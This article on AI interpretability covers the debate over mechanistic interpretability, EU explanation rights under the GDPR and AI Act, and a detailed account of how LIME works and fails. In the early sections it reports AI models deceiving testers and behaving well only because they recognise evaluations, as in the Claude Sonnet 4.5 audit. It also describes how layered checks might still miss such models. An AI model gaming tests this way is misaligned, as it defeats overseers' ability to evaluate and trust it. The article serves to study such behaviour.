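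Researchers can also test the claim behind the incompleteness argument, that explanations help people find faults nobody has specified. They can plant a fault in a model and see whether people who haven't been told what it is can find it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes such an exercise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). One team gave a model a problem, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, although the teams knew there was something to find, and the tools seem to have been helpful but not essential.

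### Is understanding advanced AI a priority?

Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether the inner workings of the most capable models deserve so much attention. The dispute is mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network by identifying the neurons and groups of neurons behind its behavior. Methods such as LIME need only a model's inputs and outputs, but the case for them is similar.

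Amodei compares developing a generative model to growing a plant. Developers set the conditions in which the model grows rather than programming its behaviour, and they can't predict the structure that results. Tests will therefore always miss some failures. For example, researchers can only discover that a trick makes a model reveal dangerous information by trying it, and there are a huge number of possible tricks. If they could see what information the model contains and how its safeguards work, they might be able to block such tricks systematically.

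So far, this is the same as Doshi-Velez and Kim's reasoning about safety, but Amodei adds the possibility that a model might deceive its testers. A system trying to appear harmless would behave well in tests, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence of its aims. Amodei compares this to asking people whether they are terrorists, which has some use but is obviously unreliable. If deception is a real possibility, evidence from inside the model is valuable even after extensive tests with perfect results.

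The long-term goal is a check-up for AI, like an MRI scan, that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025, Amodei was willing to bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Amodei worried that AI would advance faster than interpretability. Amodei thought systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how they work.

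A month later, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied that the project rests on a misunderstanding of what neural networks are. They see a network as a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to build a much smaller model that does the same.

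A summary must leave things out, and they expect it to leave out the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and those are often the ones in which a system becomes dangerous. This is a strong objection to the incompleteness argument as it applies to safety, because it implies that an explanation short enough to understand will tend to omit the failures that people couldn't list.

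The compression argument has less force against more limited aims. The short statement "This classifier relies on ratings" leaves out nearly everything a network with 100 million parameters does, but it is still worth knowing. Similarly, a doctor can diagnose a disease without a complete theory of the body. The argument rules out only a short explanation that also guarantees there is nothing else to find.

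Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record, listing methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. These include saliency maps and an analysis of the language model Chinchilla that took months and only partly explained the model's behaviour on a single task. They also include the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate mixed concepts, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into tracing mechanisms and more into representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Both sides have a stake in the debate, since Hendrycks has helped to develop representation engineering and Amodei hopes that interpretability will give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

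They also complain that neurons often respond to several unrelated features, but the 2026 studies by Goodfire and Anthropic largely contradict this. However, a large model may need hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token, as one would expect from the compression argument.

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends the research but expects less of it. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda agrees that a clever enough deceptive AI could pass any behavioural test, and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But Nanda argues that anyone who rejects behavioural tests as unreliable should hold interpretability to the same standard. Interpretability tools introduce their own errors, and it is hard to be very confident about any complicated property of a complicated system, whatever the method.

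Readers of the post argued about how much of a model one must understand to be sure it contains no deception. One suggested that 99.9% might be enough to be useful. Another replied that existing explanations account for more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they try to explain.

Nanda recommends interpretability as one of several safeguards, alongside others such as reading a model's written reasoning and setting traps to reveal its intentions. The value of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail in different cases. Suppose each of three checks misses one deceptive model in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one deceptive model in a thousand, which matches the 99.9% that Nanda tentatively gives as a meaning for "highly reliable". If they all miss the same models, three checks are no better than one. Evidence from inside a model is attractive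 because it might fail for different reasons than evidence from behaviour, but no one knows how different those reasons would be in a model capable enough to evade both.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, explains why Nanda's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from testing concrete predictions. For example, it expected a classifier built from a few interpretable concepts to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team now judges its work by practical tasks with measurable results and tries the simplest method first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda praised probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's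 internal vectors, as a "really boring technique" that works.

The team's main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the company's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal vectors that corresponded to this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Side effects from the subtraction are hard to rule out, but the result suggests that the model scored 0% partly because it recognised the tests.

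This is a clear case of incompleteness, since the model passed the specified test but the aim behind the test was not met. Looking inside the model helped expose the gap, as Amodei would hope. But the researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model, and they got what they needed by changing it, without explaining its reasoning. Krishnan could also cite the example, because the researchers directly pursued their real aim, a trustworthy test.

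*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to this change of course, calling the case for it appealing but "quietly broken". *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that only the ambitious programme could produce guarantees, for instance that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, whereas the pragmatic one seems only to strengthen existing methods. This is true if such guarantees are possible, which Nanda doubts. So far, the evidence favours the modest case, since interpretability has helped people find particular problems but nobody has used it to show that a large model has none.

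### Does EU law require explanations?

Doshi-Velez and Kim also gave a legal reason for urgency. They wrote that European Union regulation would, by 2018, require algorithms that significantly affect users to provide explanations. They meant the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Its text is less definite about this requirement than they suggested.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it allows them, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. A right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in Recital 71, part of the non-binding preamble. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but legal scholars disagreed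 for years about whether this meant the reasons for a particular decision or just a general description of the system.

The law can require an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get that result from her personal data. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, but a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must give any information it considers a trade secret to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

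The GDPR does give people a right to an explanation, but only for automated decisions, and the Court confirmed it almost seven years after the date in the paper. Automated decisions are a broader category than they sound, since the Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be one if a lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a separate right that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. The decision must rely on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

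It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. In July 2026, however, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, this postponed the main rules for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027, but did not change the dates of provisions it did not specifically address. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it is not in the postponed part of the Act. But that part includes the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

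Under the amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act also does not bind suppliers or users of high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the postponed rules begin to apply, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. It therefore seems that few people will be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and someone turned down by an older system may have to wait longer.

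Neither law sets a technical test for whether an explanation is faithful, but the Court requires an account of the principles "actually applied", which a merely plausible explanation would not satisfy. A company that uses a simple scoring formula can work out from it how different data would have changed the result. With a deep network, the company would have to alter the input, rerun the model and generalise from the results, so its answer would depend on which alterations it chose.

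## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME explains one prediction at a time by altering the input, rerunning the model and generalising from the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", and "model-agnostic" means that it works with any model, because it needs only the model's outputs. In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), Knab, Marton and colleagues still count it among the most prominent methods of this kind, but they also describe many proposals for fixing its weaknesses.

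### From a text to a list of words

LIME uses the steps below to explain why a classifier gave a text a particular label. The numbers are the default settings listed in *lime package*, the documentation for the software that LIME's creators released.

1. List the distinct words in the text. If there are d of them, represent the text as a row of d ones.
2. Pick a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, and then pick s of the words at random. Delete every copy of those words from the text, and change their ones to zeros. The result is a perturbation.
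3. Repeat step 2 until there are 5,000 texts, counting the original.
4. Run the model on each text and record the probability of the label.
5. Give each text a closeness weight, which is larger the fewer words the text has lost.
6. Choose up to K words to appear in the explanation. The default is ten.
7. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the ones and zeros of the chosen words. Errors on texts with a large closeness weight count for more.
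8. Show the chosen words with their weights in the linear model, largest first.

The blog post *LIME* (April 2016), by the method's creators, uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as an example. Step 2 might turn this into "I hate movie", "I this movie" or "I hate". If the probability of "negative" drops whenever "hate" is missing and hardly changes otherwise, the linear model will give "hate" a large weight and the other words weights near zero.

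Each weight estimates how much its word adds to the probability. In another example from the post, a classifier sorts newsgroup messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. It gives one message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME gives the words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's output without them is close to that. Both words come from the message's header, so the explanation also shows that the classifier is using something unrelated to religion.

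The ones and zeros don't have to resemble anything inside the model. When LIME deletes "hate", BERT converts the remaining words to vectors as usual, and LIME doesn't use those vectors. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore distinguish the features a model uses from the "interpretable representation" LIME uses to describe them. For images, they use patches of similar pixels instead of words and remove a patch by greying it out.

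By default, LIME's software splits a text at every character other than a letter, digit or underscore. A rating such as "9/10" therefore becomes two words, "9" and "10", which LIME can delete separately. LIME never deletes punctuation, so it can't assign importance to a full stop, although a full stop was on BERT's list of important tokens for the burrito review.

By default, LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so "never" gets one weight even if it occurs twice and only one occurrence affects the prediction. An alternative setting treats each occurrence separately and replaces it with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ". The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order. Practically all deep text models do, so the default is suited to bag-of-words models, for which LIME is least needed.

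### What LIME minimises

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a text x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x, x′ | The original text, and the same text as a row of d ones |
| z, z′ | A perturbation, and the same perturbation as ones and zeros |
| f(z) | The model's output for z, such as the probability of "positive" |
| G | The kinds of simple model allowed as explanations |
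| g(z′) | The output of one such simple model, the surrogate, for z′ |
| π_x(z) | The closeness weight of z |
| L(f, g, π_x) | How badly the surrogate imitates the model near x |
| Ω(g) | How complex the surrogate is |
| ξ(x) | The resulting explanation |

The formula allows various choices for G, L and Ω. G could be the set of all decision trees, for example, with Ω measuring their depth. The paper uses linear models, for which g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the words that are present. (The software adds a constant.) For L, it uses the weighted squared error

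L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over all the perturbations. Suppose the model gives a perturbation a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate predicts 0.7. The squared error is 0.04, so a perturbation with a closeness weight of 0.5 adds 0.02 to L.

Ω(g) is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise. An infinite penalty rules a surrogate out, so LIME looks for the most accurate one that uses at most K words.

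Finding the best set of words exactly is usually impractical because there are too many sets to try. A text with 100 distinct words contains about 1.2 billion sets of six. Ribeiro and colleagues use a shortcut called K-Lasso. The Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A high enough penalty makes every weight zero, and as the penalty falls, more words get non-zero weights. K-Lasso lowers the penalty until K words have non-zero weights. It then refits a linear model to those words without the penalty, which would make their weights too small.

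The software offers K-Lasso only as an option. By default, when K is six or less, it starts with no words and repeatedly adds whichever word improves the fit most. Choosing six words out of 100 this way takes 585 small regressions. When K is larger than six, the software fits a linear model to all the words and keeps the K words with the largest weights, positive or negative. The final fit uses ridge regression, which mildly penalizes large weights. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, point out that this penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a text of a few dozen distinct words.

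Most of the computing time goes into running the model. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

### How close is "local"?

LIME measures the distance between a perturbation and the original by the angle between their rows of ones and zeros. The cosine of the angle between two rows is their product (here the number of words still present, d − s) divided by the product of their lengths, √d and √(d − s). This simplifies to √(1 − s/d). The cosine distance is 1 minus that, and the closeness weight is

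π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2v²))

where v is the kernel width, the setting that decides how quickly a perturbation loses weight as it differs more from the original. Mardaoui and Garreau write the default as v = 0.25. The software calls it 25 because it multiplies distances by 100. The original paper has σ² in place of 2v², which amounts to the same formula with a differently scaled width.

The table gives the closeness weights for a text with 16 distinct words at the default width and at a narrower one.

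| Words deleted | Weight at v = 0.25 | Weight at v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 0.14 | less than 0.0001 |

At the default width, a text that has lost half its words still gets about half the weight of the original. Such texts are also common, because LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words. For a 16-word text, about 56% of the perturbations lack at least half the words, and together they have 22% of the total closeness weight. After weighting, the average perturbation keeps 11 of the 16 words, so the explanation is only loosely local. In a text with 100 distinct words, only about 50 of the 5,000 samples are missing exactly one word.

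LIME's distance formula depends only on the proportion of words deleted. Deleting "not" therefore moves a text as far from the original as deleting "the", although a reader would say that only deleting "not" changes the meaning. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width.

A wide neighbourhood helps when either of two words in a text would be enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 1 if it contains "wonderful" or "masterpiece", and 0 otherwise. If a review contains both, deleting either word alone changes nothing, but LIME often deletes both. For a review of 16 distinct words, LIME's default settings give each of these two words a weight of about 0.35 and all the others a weight close to zero. This identifies the right words but understates their joint effect, since the two weights add up to 0.70, while deleting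 both words lowers the probability by 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues make a related point about gradient-based explanations, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. When a model is very confident, the probability has levelled off, so the gradient is near zero whatever the words are. Deleting many words at once can move the text out of this flat region.

### A fit by hand

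If each word adds a fixed amount to a model's output, LIME should recover those amounts. In the bag-of-words classifier from earlier, each word adds a fixed amount to the score, though not to the probability. The weights were −1.2 for "predictable", −0.9 for "lacks" and +0.5 for "energy", plus a constant of +0.1. The review "predictable, lacks energy" has only eight versions, so one can list them all. LIME's fit uses only their scores and closeness weights, not the classifier's own weights.

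| Words kept | Score | Closeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| predictable, lacks, energy | −1.5 | 1 |
| lacks, energy | −0.3 | 0.76 |
| predictable, energy | −0.6 | 0.76 |
| predictable, lacks | −2.0 | 0.76 |
| predictable | −1.1 | 0.24 |
| lacks | −0.8 | 0.24 |
| energy | +0.6 | 0.24 |
| none | +0.1 | 0.0003 |

The surrogate has four unknown numbers, namely a weight for each word and a constant. The first four rows are enough to find candidates for them:

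- "predictable": −1.5 − (−0.3) = −1.2
- "lacks": −1.5 − (−0.6) = −0.9
- "energy": −1.5 − (−2.0) = +0.5
- constant: −1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.1

We can then test them on the other four rows. For "predictable" alone, the surrogate predicts 0.1 − 1.2 = −1.1, which is correct, and the last three rows match as well. L is therefore zero, its lowest possible value, because a sum of squares is never negative.

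No other surrogate does as well. If the weight of "lacks" were −1.0 instead of −0.9 and the other numbers stayed the same, the prediction would be off by 0.1 in each of the four texts that contain the word, and L would be about 0.03, counting each text once. The solution is therefore the classifier's own weights, apart from the tiny effect of the ridge penalty in the software.

The closeness weights made no difference here because the linear model matched every output exactly. When no linear model can do that, the weights affect which texts it fits more closely. This would happen even with the same classifier if LIME explained its probability, as it normally does, because the probability levels off near 0 and 1.

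Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the result holds for any number of words, not just three. With enough samples, LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, and a model that only checks whether one word is present gets a weight of 1 for that word and 0 for the rest. Any model in which the presence of each word adds a fixed amount is a sum of such checks. The proof assumes that LIME fits all the words instead of at most K.

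### How many words should an explanation have?

LIME's objective balances fidelity, which L measures, against simplicity, which Ω measures. An explanation that uses more words can approximate the model more closely but is harder to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues treat simplicity as a requirement in its own right because nobody can understand a prediction from hundreds of weights, even if they can inspect each one.

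With the paper's choice of Ω, whoever sets K decides how simple the explanation must be, and LIME then maximises fidelity within that limit. The formula therefore doesn't find the best balance between fidelity and simplicity. A gradual penalty, such as one that rises slightly with every extra word, would produce a compromise between them, but someone would still have to decide how much fidelity must improve to justify another word. The paper keeps K constant and leaves other possibilities to future work.

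The conflict can be severe even for a very simple model. Suppose that a text has 16 distinct words and each adds 0.02 to the probability. A surrogate with all 16 words would be perfect. To measure how much worse a shorter one is, the software reports R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. These are the values at the default width:

| Words in the explanation | R² |
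|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.00 |

The limit also distorts the weights of the words that remain. In the six-word explanation, each word gets a weight of about 0.035 instead of 0.02. The number of deletions varies between perturbations, so a text that has kept one word has probably kept more of the others too. If the surrogate leaves out the other words, it attributes part of their effect to the six it includes. A reader would miss ten words that matter as much as the six and overestimate the effect of deleting one of the six. The problem is smaller when a few words dominate the prediction.

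A companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), suggests using the measured fidelity to set the explanation's length. One could include as many words as it takes to be faithful, show an explanation only if it is accurate enough, or fit several kinds of surrogate and keep the most faithful. Any of these would be better than a fixed K. However, R² measures how well the surrogate fits the perturbations, so a high value shows that the explanation is accurate for texts with words removed at random, which may not be the texts people care about.

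### A few explanations to represent a whole model

Someone deciding whether to use a classifier wants to know how it behaves in general, but has time to read only a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues propose choosing these with a method called submodular pick, which aims to cover the words that matter most across many texts without showing the same ones repeatedly.

First, LIME explains every text in a collection. The results form a table W with a row for each text and a column for each word, in which W_ij is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of text i, ignoring its sign. The importance of word j is then the square root of its column total:

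I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij)

The square root makes importance grow more slowly than the total. If the weights are all equal, a word that appears in 100 explanations is ten times as important as a word that appears in one. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in them, counting each word once.

In this invented example, every weight has size 1. "Masterpiece" appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3 ≈ 1.73. "Spielberg", "enjoyable" and "dull" appear in two each (1.41), and "animated" appears in one (1.00).

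| Review | Words in its explanation | Coverage alone | Added after choosing review 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | masterpiece, spielberg | 3.15 | 0 |
| 2 | masterpiece, spielberg, enjoyable | 4.56 | |
| 3 | masterpiece, enjoyable | 3.15 | 0 |
| 4 | dull | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 5 | dull, animated | 2.41 | 2.41 |

A person who can read only two explanations should start with review 2, which has the highest coverage. Reviews 1 and 3 have the next highest coverage, but they add nothing that review 2 doesn't already cover. Review 5 adds the most, and reviews 2 and 5 together cover all five words.

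The algorithm does the same, adding at each step the explanation that increases coverage most. This doesn't necessarily find the best possible set. Finding that set is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for solving the problem in general. But coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation never adds more coverage to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. For functions like this, a standard theorem guarantees that the step-by-step choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

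By default, the software explains 1,000 randomly chosen texts and shows five of the explanations. At 5,000 samples per text, this takes five million runs of the model, which requires little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a large language model.

Submodular pick gives a sample of a model's behaviour, not a full global explanation. Because the table ignores signs, a word that counts in favour in one text and against in another looks the same as a word with a consistent effect. The method also favours words that matter often, so it would probably miss a rare hidden trigger, as would any small set of local explanations.

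### Why treat the model as a black box?

Ribeiro and colleagues chose not to have LIME use a network's parameters, although developers usually have them. They explain why in the companion paper. They want developers to be free to use the most accurate model available. They also think an accurate sentiment classifier that people can understand as a whole is probably infeasible, because the vocabulary is too large for a short set of rules and because words interact, as in negation. Whether interpretable models have to be less accurate is disputed, but the other reasons don't depend on it.

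One reason to keep the explanation separate from the model is that people need different explanations of the same model. A developer looking for faults may want the evidence for and against a prediction, while someone else may only want to know what would have changed the outcome. People also differ in how much they will read. The paper mentions one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently analysed 29,050. With a separate explanation, one can change its form and length without retraining the model. The explanation can also use words even if the model's features are embeddings, which would make no sense to a reader.

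Another reason is that an organisation can keep the same kind of explanation when it replaces its model, so its staff don't have to learn a new one. It can also compare two very different models side by side. Ribeiro and colleagues compare two sentiment classifiers, a linear model of single words and an LSTM, on the sentence "This is not bad." LIME explains both with a bar chart of word weights. For the LSTM, "not" and "bad" both have positive weights, because only the two together make the sentence favourable.

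That example shows the drawback of a common format as well as its benefit. As with "never" and "fails", the weights don't show that the two words work as a pair, so a reader could conclude from the chart that "bad" by itself counts as praise.

The most basic limit the two papers acknowledge is that an explanation can only include features that are in the representation. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of patches can express this, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A text classifier that favours long reviews would pose a similar problem. Deleting any word makes a review shorter, so LIME would presumably give every word a small weight, and the explanation would not show that length mattered.

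Ribeiro and colleagues also accept that if a model is highly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They recommend estimating the explanation's fidelity, which R² makes possible, and showing it to the user. They leave open how many samples LIME needs and how to apply submodular pick to images, where a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

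The companion paper adds that a flexible model may use the same word differently in different texts, so local explanations can seem to contradict one another. It is also harder to act on what one learns from a black box. Experts can sometimes correct an interpretable model directly, whereas the only feedback Ribeiro and colleagues had tried with LIME was removing bad features and retraining. They concede that a black box would be unacceptable where legal or ethical reasons require exact explanations, as they may for some uses. They also concede that an interpretable model may be preferable if it is just as accurate with a few well-chosen features.

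## When does LIME go wrong on text, and can it be repaired?

LIME's explanations of BERT are hard to check because nobody knows the correct ones. Mardaoui and Garreau therefore studied models so simple that the correct explanation is obvious, and derived the weights LIME gives to words. LIME does well on most of these models. It has problems when words change each other's effect on the prediction, when the weights depend on the settings or on chance, and when deleting words leaves text that nobody would write. Researchers have proposed remedies for each problem, but fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

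### What LIME provably gets right

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same text give slightly different weights. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights settle down as the number of perturbations grows, and they give a formula for the values the weights approach. For a text with many distinct words and a very wide neighbourhood, the formula is roughly

weight of word j ≈ 3 × (A_j − A)

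where A_j is the model's average output over the perturbations that contain word j, and A is the average of A_j over all the words in the text. A word therefore gets a large weight if the output tends to be higher than usual when the word is there.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when a review contains "masterpiece" and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1 over the perturbations that contain "masterpiece" and about 2/3 over those that contain any other given word. LIME therefore correctly gives "masterpiece" a weight of 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1.

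LIME also finds the right words when a model needs several of them together, but it understates their effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if p particular words are all present. It follows from Mardaoui and Garreau's results that, with a wide neighbourhood, each of these words gets a weight of about

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

This is 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two words and 0.3 for each of three. For a text with 16 distinct words at the default kernel width, the same formulas give about 1, 0.65 and 0.45. Yet in the three-word case, deleting any one of the words would lower the output by 1.

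Mardaoui and Garreau tested a more complicated rule, which outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". When a review contains all three words, deleting any single word leaves the output at 1. LIME still identifies all three, because it often deletes several words at once. With a wide neighbourhood, it gives "food" a weight of 0.7 and the other two 0.2 each. They ran LIME 100 times at its default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, and the weights clustered around the values their theory predicts for those settings.

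The result is nearly as good for linear classifiers, many of which use TF-IDF values instead of plain word counts. A word's TF-IDF value is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the rest of the collection. The software scales these values so that their squares add up to 1 in each text. LIME's weight for a word is then about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. A word with a coefficient of 2 and a TF-IDF value of 0.2 contributes 0.4 to the score, but LIME gives it a weight of about 0.54. The weight is too high because deleting some words makes the scaled values of the remaining ones grow. The factor is about the same for every word, so it doesn't change their ranking.

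Mardaoui and Garreau also prove that a certain number of perturbations is always enough, but this guarantee is too pessimistic to be useful in practice. The number grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the distinct words multiplies it by 512. At the default kernel width, it also includes a factor of about 10^69. In the experiments, 5,000 perturbations worked well, and no worse for a review with 52 distinct words than for one with 29. With only 50 perturbations, the weights varied wildly.

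These proofs establish which weights LIME converges to, but a list of weights may still describe a model poorly if the model responds to combinations of words.

### Words that work together

Suppose that a model gives the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" the (invented) score

f = 0.5 − 0.3 never − 0.3 fails + 0.6 never × fails + 0.3 impress

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is deleted. The other words have no effect. The sentence then has eight versions that matter:

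| Words kept | Score with "impress" | Score without "impress" |
|---|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| only "never" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| only "fails" | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If we fit a linear model to all eight versions and count them equally, "never" gets a weight of 0, because the word raises the score by 0.3 when "fails" is present and lowers it by 0.3 when "fails" is absent. "Fails" gets a weight of 0 for the same reason, so only "impress" has a nonzero weight, 0.3. The variance of the eight scores is 0.045 and the linear model explains 0.0225 of it, so R² is 0.5. A reader would conclude from these weights that "never fails" has nothing to do with the prediction.

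If we count only the original sentence and the three versions with a single deletion, all three words get 0.3, because each deletion lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5. The linear model fits these four texts perfectly. But it predicts that deleting both "never" and "fails" would lower the score to 0.2, and the score actually stays at 0.8.

LIME's kernel width determines where its explanation falls between these extremes. The next table includes the weights that Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give for LIME if the sentence belongs to a review with 16 distinct words and the other 13 have no effect.

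| Texts that count in the fit | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All versions equally | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| LIME, default width (v = 0.25) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LIME, narrower width (v = 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Original and single deletions only | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Changing the kernel width can't make the explanation show that "never" and "fails" work as a pair, because LIME's linear model has no term for interactions between words. Using more perturbations doesn't help either, since it only makes the estimate of 0.09 more precise.

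One remedy is to replace the linear surrogate with a regression tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests, as Sokol and Flach (2020) did in *LIMEtree*. A tree that tests for "never", "fails" and "impress" has eight leaves and reproduces the invented model exactly. Sokol and Flach tested their method on images. In one photograph, which a network labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%, LIME gave two neighbouring patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. But when they hid everything except the first patch, the probability was still 77%, and showing the second as well raised it only to 81%. The weights didn't show that the patches were largely redundant. A tree can show this, but a tree that covers every combination of just 20 words has about a million leaves.

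### Searching for the important combinations

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find interactions in much longer texts. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for every possible set of words, with a present word coded as +1 and a masked word as −1. In this form, the invented model becomes

f = 0.5 + 0.15 never × fails + 0.15 impress

Only three of the eight possible terms remain, and "never" and "fails" no longer have separate terms. SPEX relies on real models also having few large terms.

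SPEX masks words in planned patterns to find the large terms without trying every set. We can illustrate this with the invented model. First, we either keep both "never" and "fails" or mask both, with and without "impress". The product never × fails is then always +1, so the average score is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. Next, we reverse "never" in each of these texts, masking it where it was kept and keeping it where it was masked. The product is now always −1, and the average falls to 0.35. Reversing "fails" instead has the same effect, but reversing only "impress" leaves the average at 0.65. The hidden term must therefore involve "never" and "fails" but not "impress".

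SPEX does this for hundreds of words at once. It takes its patterns from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy transmissions. The pattern of changed and unchanged signs identifies the words in a large term, even if many small terms add noise to the result. SPEX then subtracts that term and looks for the next one.

Kang and colleagues tested how well explanations predict a model's output when random words or sentences are masked. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that give each part of the input a single score. In one question-answering example, the answer depended on three of 128 sentences, and SPEX identified those three as the most important group of that size.

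Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by the language model GPT-4o mini. In a variant of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model nevertheless rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. An explanation with one number per word attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found that both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever" together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. The interaction is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

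SPEX's drawback is that it has to run the model about 20,000 times for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs because it uses another regularity. When an interaction is large, the interactions among subsets of its members are usually large too. For example, if the term for three words is large, the terms for pairs of those words tend to be large. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one member from an important set left another important set more than 80% of the time.

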